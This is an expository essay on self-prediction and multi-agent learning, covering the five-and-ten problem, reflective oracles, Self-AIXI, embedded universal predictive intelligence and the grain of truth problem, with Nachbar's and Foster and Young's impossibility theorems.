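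Foster and Hart defend calibration on the grounds that it makes forecasts useful to other people. A traveller who arrives in a strange city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%, without first learning what the local forecasters mean by 70%. They also describe an online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its uncalibrated sales forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped making the correction. This is a good reason to want calibrated forecasts, but it doesn't answer the objection about knowledge. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but doesn't help the traveller decide which days to take an umbrella.

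## Predicting one's own actions exactly

In Dawid's example, the rain depended on a forecast that someone else had announced. An agent that plans ahead has the same difficulty with its own behaviour. For example, a year's gym membership is worth buying only if the buyer will go often enough, so a careful buyer first predicts how often they will go, and the prediction may change how often they do. Calibration only required the right frequencies in the long run, but a planner would like to know each action in advance, or at least its exact probability.

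### No predictor for the programs that consult it

Let R be a program that takes the text of any program and always returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that that program outputs 1. For every such R, there is a program that always halts and for which R's estimate is wrong by at least 1/2.

The proof again uses Contrary, which runs R on Contrary's own text, then outputs 0 if R's estimate is 1/2 or more and 1 otherwise. R is therefore off by at least 1/2. Contrary halts because R does. A predictor that always prints 1/2 is off by exactly 1/2, so no computable predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

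Plenty of programs can predict themselves, such as one that always outputs 0 and stores that prediction. But an agent can't learn its next action by running a copy of itself. Suppose it always simulates its current decision, step by step to the end, before it acts. If it acted after N steps, the simulation would take at least N steps and acting would take at least one more, so N would be at least N + 1, which is impossible. The agent therefore never acts. A faster computer doesn't help, because the simulated agent has just as many steps to run. If the agent stops the simulation after a million steps, it does act, but it has learned nothing about its choice, because the simulated copy was still running its own simulation.

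An agent can predict its later decisions by simulating them if there is a last one. But if it has two options at each decision, it has to simulate what it would do after each option, so every further decision at least doubles the work. With 30 decisions to go, it has to simulate over a billion endings, and with no last decision it never finishes.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can prove what a program does without running it, but reasoning this way about its own choice can lead it to make a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the value of the bill it takes and U the amount it receives. The agent knows its own program and the world's program, which sets U equal to A.

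The agent spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. This looks safe, since no such proof should exist. But let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof short enough for the agent to find. Then the agent takes the $5.
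2. In that case U = 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if S has a short enough proof, S is true. The agent's theory can prove this from the texts of the two programs.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S does have such a proof if the search is long enough. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. But "If A = 10 then U = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent uses it as a reason not to take the $10. An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined, because it is 0/0.

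Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could look for short proofs first and act on what it learns about the two bills. It then takes the $10 in this simple world, but if we rewrite the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof may be the shortest again. The agent could also allow for hardware faults, so that no action has probability 0. But it might then reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, that a damaged agent would do badly, and that it should always turn left.

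A more promising rule is for the agent to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This uses Contrary's trick to keep the agent from predicting its own choice, so it can learn from the results. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with one random theft, but an employer who could read the applicant's program would never hire someone whose policy is to steal.

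### Asking which side of a threshold

Reflective oracles relax the requirement of exact prediction at a single point. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition, which is simplest for programs that output 0 or 1. The programs may toss coins and ask a device O whether a program T outputs 1 on an input x with probability above a fraction p. O answers yes to each such question with a probability fixed for that question, and repeated answers are independent.

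O is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q such that

P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0),

and O always answers yes when p < q and always answers no when p > q. When p = q, it may answer yes with any probability. If T is certain to output 0 or 1, the two ends of the inequality are equal, so q is exactly the probability that T outputs 1. T may itself consult O. For programs with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues give each output its own q and require these numbers to add up to 1.

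Suppose Contrary now asks O whether Contrary's probability q of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if O answers yes and 1 if O answers no. If O answers yes with probability r, then q = 1 − r.

1. If q were above 1/2, O would always answer yes. Then r = 1 and q = 0, a contradiction.
2. If q were below 1/2, O would always answer no. Then r = 0 and q = 1, another contradiction.
3. So q = 1/2, and O answers yes exactly half the time.

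With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same steps give q = 0.3 and r = 0.7, the values that Christiano and colleagues' reasoner gave to the sentence W and its negation.

Contrary might try to get around this by estimating q. It can ask about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, narrowing q to an interval of length 1/1024 after ten questions. If a question asks about the exact value of q, the answer is random, but q remains an endpoint of the interval whichever answer Contrary gets. Suppose Contrary then does the opposite of whatever its estimate makes more likely. If all of O's answers were definite, Contrary would be deterministic, so its estimate would correctly be close to 0 or 1, but its action would contradict that estimate. So at least one of the questions must ask about the exact value of q and get a random answer. A program can use the oracle to estimate q to any precision, but it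 can never confirm that q is exactly 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to make choices. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, and the results have utilities between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that simulates the world once with each action, getting utilities u₀ and u₁, and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent asks O whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Suppose action 1 is taking the $10, with utility 1, and action 0 is taking the $5, with utility 0.5. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent always takes the $10. When the two actions are equally good, the agent may choose at random.

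The agent only asks about E and never runs it, so the simulated world can contain copies of the agent without starting an endless chain of simulations. The agent avoids the trap with the $5 because its designers have given it a description of the world with a gap where the action goes. Demski and Garrabrant argue that finding this gap is most of the difficulty, since an agent that is part of the world can't observe how the world depends on its choice.

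### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof resembles the one for Christiano and colleagues' self-referential probabilities. Start with any two lists. The first gives a probability of yes for every question, and the second gives every program, at every possible stage of its run, a probability of eventually outputting 1. We then revise both lists:

- The answer to a question about T and p becomes a certain yes if T's entry in the second list is above p, and a certain no if it is below. If they are equal, any probability is allowed.
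- A program about to carry out an ordinary step gets the entry of the state it moves to.
- A program about to toss a coin gets the average of the entries for the two results, weighted by their chances.
- A program about to consult O also gets a weighted average, using the probability of yes in the first list.
- A program that has just output 1 gets 1, and one that has just output 0 gets 0.

A fixed point is a pair of lists that is a revision of itself. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The extended theorem guarantees a fixed point if the revisions satisfy the same kinds of conditions as before. The revisions satisfy them because the answer is unconstrained when T's entry equals p, just as the reflection principle leaves the endpoints of its intervals unconstrained.

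At a fixed point, the second list is accurate. Induction on n shows that each program's entry is at least the probability that it outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. As n goes to infinity, these bounds become the inequality in the definition of a reflective oracle.

### Programs that never halt

Suppose a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can in effect divide the missing 0.5 between the two outputs in any proportion, so q, the probability it assigns to output 1, can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. For any T, Wyeth and colleagues describe another program that outputs 1 with probability exactly q and halts with probability 1. This program draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while narrowing down q by querying the oracle. It stops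 as soon as it can determine which number is larger, and it never has to run T. They can therefore list all the probabilistic predictors that programs can produce with the oracle's help, without first working out which programs halt.

A reflective oracle can't in general be used to determine whether a program halts. Let T run a program M and then output 1. If M halts, q = 1, but q may also be 1 if M runs forever. Some reflective oracles do solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, because the existence proof lets us set q = 0 whenever such an M runs forever and build the rest of the oracle around these choices.

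Other reflective oracles are much weaker. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that at least one is limit-computable. In Wyeth and colleagues' version of the proof, a program searches for such an oracle in stages. At stage k, a candidate answers the first k questions with probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The search program runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects the candidate if its answers conflict with the results. It then tries to extend a surviving candidate to another question, changing each earlier probability by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and goes back a stage if no extension survives.

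A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers would pass every test, so the search can always continue. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program returns to any stage only finitely often. Each answer therefore eventually settles, and the limit of the answers is a reflective oracle. As with the program that completes a theory, an observer can't tell whether more changes will follow.

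No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could compute O's probability of answering yes to within 1/3, Contrary could run it on the question about itself and do the opposite of the more likely answer. Contrary would use no randomness, so O would have to give a definite answer. Contrary could identify that answer despite the error and make it wrong. Leike and colleagues use the same argument to show that no single method can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Such a method would work with the limit-computable oracle, so Contrary could use it to compute when the approximations had settled to within 1/3, which leads to the same contradiction.

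### An agent that learns its own habits

AIXI plans by considering every possible future course of action. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about the policy it is following. For each possible next action, it calculates the discounted reward it expects if its later actions follow the policy mixture. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, then updates the policy mixture on that action. Similarly, someone deciding about the gym this way would predict their future attendance from their past record instead of planning an ideal schedule.

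For the agent to learn to predict itself, its actual policy should be among those in the mixture. Catt and colleagues assumed this but didn't construct a set of policies for which it holds. The set of all computable policies doesn't work, because a mixture of them is not computable. An agent that relies on this mixture generally isn't computable either, so its policy is not in the set.

Wyeth and colleagues fix a reflective oracle and consider all the policies that a program can follow by consulting it. They construct a policy ζ in this set that acts as a mixture of the whole set. For each policy π, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. They prove that a version of Self-AIXI that uses ζ to predict itself is also in the set. The agent can estimate the value of each action to any precision by consulting the oracle,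 and the oracle's random answers settle exact ties. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that a program can compute the agent's model of the environment to any precision, with or without the same oracle.

The agent's own policy is among those ζ covers, so the bound on the loss of Solomonoff's blend also applies to self-prediction, with c in place of the starting weight.

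Accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good choices. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI if, roughly, the mistakes it expects itself to make after an unusual action are not much worse than those it expects after its usual ones. They conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this. For some choice of the programming language that determines the hypotheses' starting weights, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally according to its own beliefs. The same is true of agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction.

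For example, an agent might believe that if it enrolled in a course, it would skip every class. It therefore never enrols, and never finds out that it would have attended. All its predictions about what it actually does can still be correct.

### Agents that are part of their own hypotheses

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about its surroundings from its own actions. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single mixture of hypotheses about the universe, each of which generates the agent's actions and observations together. After each action, the agent therefore updates its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. For example, if the agent believes the universe may contain another machine of the same make, then after choosing the left-hand door it considers the other machine more likely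 to choose the left-hand door too.

The main theorem on prediction assumes that the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its actions and observations converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

An agent that compares all its possible actions needs a second assumption, which the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, that every finite sequence of actions and observations has positive probability. This prevents the 0/0 in the choice between the two bills, but a well-defined expectation can still be absurd, as in the cosmic ray case. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes the policy look optimal and is consistent with everything the agent will observe. For example, an agent that expects disaster from any change in its behaviour will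 never make a change, so it will never see evidence that it is wrong.

The first assumption requires a set of hypotheses that includes both every computable universe and universes containing these agents. The paper constructs such a set with a reflective oracle, and proves that a program with access to the oracle can carry out the agent's policy even if the agent plans over an infinite future. If the rest of the universe is also a program with access to that oracle, the whole universe is in the set.

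The paper also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture ρ of programs that output a universe's history bit by bit and may consult an oracle about ρ itself. The oracle answers questions of the form "after history h, does ρ give the next bit b a probability above p?" It answers correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random. Since ρ and the oracle depend on each other, the paper proves that a consistent pair exists for every suitable choice of starting weights. It also proves that the predictions of ρ converge to the truth in every universe that one of the programs generates.

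Before it outputs a bit, each program must decide how many questions it may ask the oracle, and it can't use the oracle to decide. An agent therefore can't plan exactly over an infinite future. It plans a finite number of steps ahead with a small error, and over time it increases the number of steps and reduces the error towards zero. The paper proves that universes containing such agents are still in the set.

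| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for a reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What it answers questions about | The output of any program that may consult it | The next bit, according to one mixture |
| Probability that a program never produces an output | Assigned to the outputs arbitrarily | Left out of the mixture |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | Over a finite but growing number of steps |
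| Starting weights | Agents may have different ones | All agents have the same ones |

### Waiting forever, and sharing an oracle

A reflective oracle's freedom to answer arbitrarily about programs that never halt also explains how agents that consult it can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose each version of an agent waits if the oracle says that a later version will press the button. To find out, the agent asks the oracle about a program that checks every later step and outputs 1 if it finds a press. If no version ever presses the button, this program never halts, so the oracle's rules allow it to say that the program outputs 1, and every version then waits.

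Discounting prevents this, because a program can estimate the value of waiting from a finite number of steps. The program is therefore sure to halt, and the oracle's answers about such programs are fixed. Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* both assume discounting, so their theorems don't cover an agent that doesn't care how soon someone presses the button.

Even for programs that always halt, the rules may allow several answers. Suppose the program Conformist queries the oracle about whether its own probability q of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then q can be 0, 1/2 or 1, much as the truth-teller sentence H could have several probabilities. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and each is right only about programs that consult that same oracle. If q is 1 under one oracle and 0 under another, an agent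 that relies on the first will be certain that Conformist outputs 1, and will be wrong about a copy that consults the second. It is also unclear whether the oracle for a reflective universal inductor is unique for given starting weights.

An agent that predicts only itself can reasonably use one oracle for all its beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might fit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

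## Players who predict one another and respond optimally

Each player in a game wants to predict what the others will do, but what they do depends on their own predictions. Running the other players' programs doesn't help if they try the same thing, because player 1 then simulates player 2 simulating player 1, without end. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that the players are already in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. That leaves open how players who start out knowing nothing about one another would reach an equilibrium.

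Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an answer in 1993 for repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every round and see what everyone did. A strategy specifies the odds of each action after every possible history. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it as play goes on, and maximises its expected discounted reward. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior assigns positive probability, even one in a billion, to the strategies the others are actually using, play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. They called this condition a grain of truth.

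The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the other players are optimising too. Each player's best response to its own prior has to fall inside the class of strategies that the other players' priors cover. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

### A small class that works

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the repeated game, let gₜ be the strategy that defects from round t onwards, or earlier if the other player defects first. The strategy g∞ never defects first.

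For any prior over this class, a player has a best response that is also in the class. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the player should too. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect. A patient player who is sure of facing g₁₀ does best by defecting from round 9, which is g₉. So if both players give every gₜ some probability, they have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

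*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that the class stops working if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. A player who suspects tit-for-tat may do best to offer cooperation once after a defection and give up if the offer fails, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that. The class of all strategies does contain every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

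### Nachbar's four conditions

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins $1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose at random with equal odds.

Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and considers every value equally likely at first. After seeing six heads and four tails, the matcher expects heads with probability 7/12, so shows heads for certain. The matcher's choices therefore depend on the history, but the mismatcher is sure that the matcher's probability of showing heads never changes. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one. The problem remains if each player believes the other is sophisticated enough to remember the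 last k rounds but no more, because the best response then needs a memory longer than k.

Nachbar proved that something like this goes wrong for all beliefs in a large family of games. Assign each player a set of strategies, which we can think of as those the other player takes seriously. The theorem says that the sets can't meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability requires that if both players use strategies from the sets, each one's forecasts of the other's next action become accurate, except on a vanishing fraction of rounds. If the opponent randomises, an accurate forecast gives the right odds.
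- Caution and symmetry require that if a strategy is in one set, simple variants of it are in both. In particular, the sets must include strategies that do the same calculation and then swap heads and tails.
- Purity requires that for every strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only ever takes actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency requires that each player's set contain a best response to that player's beliefs, at least to within any small error.

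The theorem holds for players of any patience if the most a player can guarantee with a definite action is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to. In matching pennies, showing heads for certain guarantees the matcher nothing, but a matcher who knows the opponent's odds can expect at least 50 cents by choosing the likelier side. For very impatient players, it is enough that neither has an action at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. The prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition, because defecting is always better within a round and guarantees 1, which is also the lowest payoff the opponent can hold a player to.

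The proof for matching pennies goes as follows:

1. Let s be a deterministic strategy in the matcher's set. By caution and symmetry, the mismatcher's set contains a strategy that works out what s will do and shows the other side. Nachbar calls this the evil twin of s.
2. Suppose the matcher plays s against the evil twin. By learnability, the matcher eventually forecasts the twin's actions almost perfectly for many rounds ahead.
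3. The matcher then expects to keep losing if it continues with s, although choosing the likelier side would bring it at least 50 cents a round. So s is not a best response to the matcher's beliefs.
4. Any best response in the set must therefore randomise. It can randomise only between equally good actions, so a deterministic strategy that always picks one of those actions is a best response too. By purity the set contains such a strategy, which contradicts step 3.

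Allowing small errors doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose a reward next round is worth 0.9 of a reward now, and the deterministic strategy only takes actions that the original gives a probability above 1/2. Then switching to the deterministic strategy multiplies the shortfall from optimal by at most 20, so an original strategy that is close enough to optimal still leads to the contradiction.

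Each player's set could contain only the strategy "choose at random with equal odds every round". Those sets are learnable and consistent, but the remaining conditions would also require "always heads" and "always tails". Also, a belief confined to the equilibrium strategy assumes what Kalai and Lehrer wanted to explain.

According to the survey *Belief Learning*, Nachbar's theorem restricts how we can model players but doesn't show that their play fails to converge. In many games, versions of the learner who assumes fixed odds do converge, even though they are wrong about each other. If a model is learnable and consistent, though, the players' beliefs must already exclude some strategies that a cautious player would have allowed for. The survey calls such beliefs "partially equilibrated".

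Convergence may also require less than learnability. When two people meet in a corridor, they can pass each other only if they step to different sides. In this game each strategy is its own evil twin, since two people who use the same strategy will block each other forever. Norman (2022) shows that for play to converge to equilibrium, players only have to be able to learn optimal play, not every combination of strategies in the sets. This weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

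### Payoffs that never tie exactly

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility result that holds whatever strategies the players consider possible, provided each player is unsure of the other's payoffs.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

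Suppose for now that they care only about the current round. If A is going to show tails for certain and B predicts well, B shows heads, and then A should have predicted that and shown heads as well. No pair of definite actions is stable, so for both to predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. Say it is B, and the history so far leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same, so

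0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake),

where u is B's utility. If nature drew B's tastes from a continuous distribution before the game, this equation has probability 0 of holding. There are only countably many possible histories, and each leads to one forecast, so with probability 1 no such equation ever holds.

The full theorem covers players with any degree of patience short of caring about all rounds equally. It starts from a finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Each payoff then shifts by an independent random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution. If the shifts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning the average squared error of its forecasts doesn't tend to zero.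 Play also fails to come close to equilibrium.

The proof is harder when players are patient, because they can threaten and reward each other without randomising. Foster and Young first show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to gain much, since each can roughly break even by randomising and their gains nearly cancel. If one player were almost certain to take a particular action, the other would foresee it and expect a large gain, so both would have to randomise for many rounds. Such a player must be indifferent between taking one action throughout those rounds and taking the other throughout. With enough rounds, and with the other payoffs held fixed, at most one value of a certain combination of payoffs makes the player indifferent, and the chance of drawing that value is 0.

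If each player in matching pennies assumes that the other's past frequencies will continue, the proportions of heads and tails tend to the equilibrium odds, even though the players choose a definite side every round and keep predicting badly. An outside observer might not notice anything wrong, for much the same reason that an ignorant weather forecaster's record can look right.

### Strategies that consult a reflective oracle

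A reflective oracle answers whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above some threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. For any fixed reflective oracle, the class of all strategies that a program with access to it can follow solves the grain of truth problem and includes every computable strategy.

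O's random answers supply the randomness that equilibrium needs. Suppose the matcher and the mismatcher know each other's programs and play a single round, in which the matcher shows heads with probability m and the mismatcher shows heads with probability n. The matcher asks O whether n is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes. The mismatcher asks O whether m is above 1/2 and shows tails if the answer is yes.

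1. If n were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, so m = 1. The mismatcher would then always show tails, so n = 0, a contradiction.
2. If n were below 1/2, the matcher would always show tails, the mismatcher would always show heads, and n would be 1, another contradiction.
3. So n = 1/2, and the same reasoning about m gives m = 1/2.

This is Contrary again, divided between two players. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, with any number of players, some strategies in the class are best responses to one another, even after histories that the players never reach.

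Players who don't know one another's strategies need beliefs about them. Wyeth and colleagues have each player predict every other player with ζ, the mixture that their version of Self-AIXI uses to predict itself. Because ζ covers every strategy in the class, these beliefs contain a grain of truth. The class also contains a best response to them, because a program can use O to compare the values of actions under these beliefs, as Self-AIXI does.

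Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. Suppose that every player in a computable repeated game knows its own payoffs, sees all actions, uses ζ as its belief about each of the others and plays a best response from the class. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which play is ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't have to know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

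In matching pennies with players who care mostly about the current round, both eventually choose nearly at random. When a game has many equilibria, as repeated games with patient players usually do, the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will approach. The theorem also covers only what actually happens, so a player may be wrong forever about how the others would react to something it never does. Kalai and Lehrer showed that one can change the strategies after histories that never occur so that they form an equilibrium with the same observed play.

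*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* stated in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to players of this kind. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, write that it didn't formulate or prove this entirely correctly. The 2016 paper never constructed the class of strategies, because it concentrated on players who don't know the game, and it wrongly claimed that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper supplies the class and the proof. It also uses a stricter definition of a reflective oracle, which extends more easily to players with more than two actions.

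### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

The class meets three of Nachbar's conditions. It is learnable because of ζ, it contains every variant of a strategy that a program can produce, and it contains best responses. It must therefore violate purity, and Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show how it does.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be all the programs that may consult the oracle, and let the two actions be 0 and 1. At step t, the strategy π queries the oracle O on whether Tₜ, given the history so far, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, say as T₅₀, and at step 50 π is certain to take the opposite action to that strategy. So no deterministic strategy in the class always takes an action that π might have taken, as purity requires.

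In matching pennies, purity fails for best responses as well as for artificial strategies like π, by the argument about evil twins. If the class contained a deterministic best response, it would also contain its evil twin, and the contradiction would follow. Deterministic best responses do exist, such as one that shows heads whenever the two sides are equal in value, but a program can't follow that rule because the oracle's random answers prevent it from recognising exact ties.

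Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the players' payoffs must be computable. The theorem is about almost all real numbers, so it can fail on any countable set, and there are only countably many computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that ζ includes programs that sometimes never halt, and that the oracle's freedom to assign their missing probability is enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

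### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to find out what game they are in. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which two players repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing what game they are in, or even that another player exists. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds, though either player could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern.

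Each player can still be acting optimally by its own beliefs. The same is true of an agent whose prior gives positive probability to every environment in the class, including the true one, but very high probability to a world in which any departure from its current pattern of behaviour leads to a reward of 0 forever.

The solution is to give up exact optimality under one's own beliefs. In a method William Thompson proposed in 1933, a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Each stretch covers all but a small share of the discounted future. If the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the share is 1/8, the player draws again after three rounds. The share shrinks over time, so the stretches get longer. A player who gives the imaginary danger a probability of 99% will still draw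 a different hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, and will eventually try something new.

The theorem for unknown games covers every computable game with finitely many players, including games in which no situation repeats. If all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that a program with access to O can generate, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response at time t tends to 1. Each player's prior weights must add up to 1 and be computable to any precision using O. Both papers conclude that limit-computable strategies can achieve this convergence, because some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

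The theorem measures a player's success against the best the player could still do from its present position. If an experiment permanently destroys half of a player's income, the player counts as having learned to act optimally once it makes the best possible use of the other half. This standard is reasonable for repeated matching pennies, but it guarantees very little for a decision that can't be undone, such as handing over control to a successor.

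### What the solution assumes

Giving up purity seems a small loss. Nachbar required it on the grounds that someone who takes a randomising strategy seriously should also consider a comparatively simple version that doesn't randomise. In this class, the deterministic version of a best response is not simpler, because it must detect ties, which no program with access to O can do. A player who ignores it is therefore not ruling out an easy option.

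Restricting payoffs to computable numbers is more questionable. Any payoff that a programmer can specify is computable, but a number drawn from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of being computable. Foster and Young's theorem holds for all beliefs, including ζ, so players with payoffs drawn from such a distribution would still fail to predict one another. One can construct a reflective oracle that encodes any particular real number, and so choose an oracle to suit the payoffs after they are drawn, but the players' shared beliefs would then depend on information that was supposed to be private. A better reply is that Foster and Young assume exact optimisation. A player who accepts a tiny loss can keep randomising when two actions are only nearly equal, although accepting such a loss does not avoid Nachbar's theorem.

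The shared oracle solves most of the problem for the players. In the single round of matching pennies, they get the equal odds from O, whose answers already have to be consistent with what both of them do, rather than working them out themselves. The proof that O exists uses a fixed-point theorem of the kind game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist. So the players' beliefs are partially equilibrated in the sense of *Belief Learning*. If they used different oracles, one player's best response might fall outside the class the other considers possible, and the theorems would no longer apply.

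Sharing an oracle doesn't make the result circular, because it doesn't reveal the players' strategies to one another. They have to learn these from experience, starting from beliefs that allow for every computable opponent, including foolish ones. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now has a rich class of strategies to apply to, which it had lacked for more than 20 years. But the solution won't fully account for how independent players could reach equilibrium until someone explains how they came to agree on an oracle.

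Convergence to a Nash equilibrium also depends on each player treating its own choice as independent of the others' choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops that assumption. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can then take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate. It may therefore prefer to cooperate, even though mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. The paper proves that such agents, given a grain of truth, approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal about the others.

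Another relaxation would drop the requirement that players have a complete hypothesis about one another. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent can use partial models that describe only some features of an opponent's behaviour.
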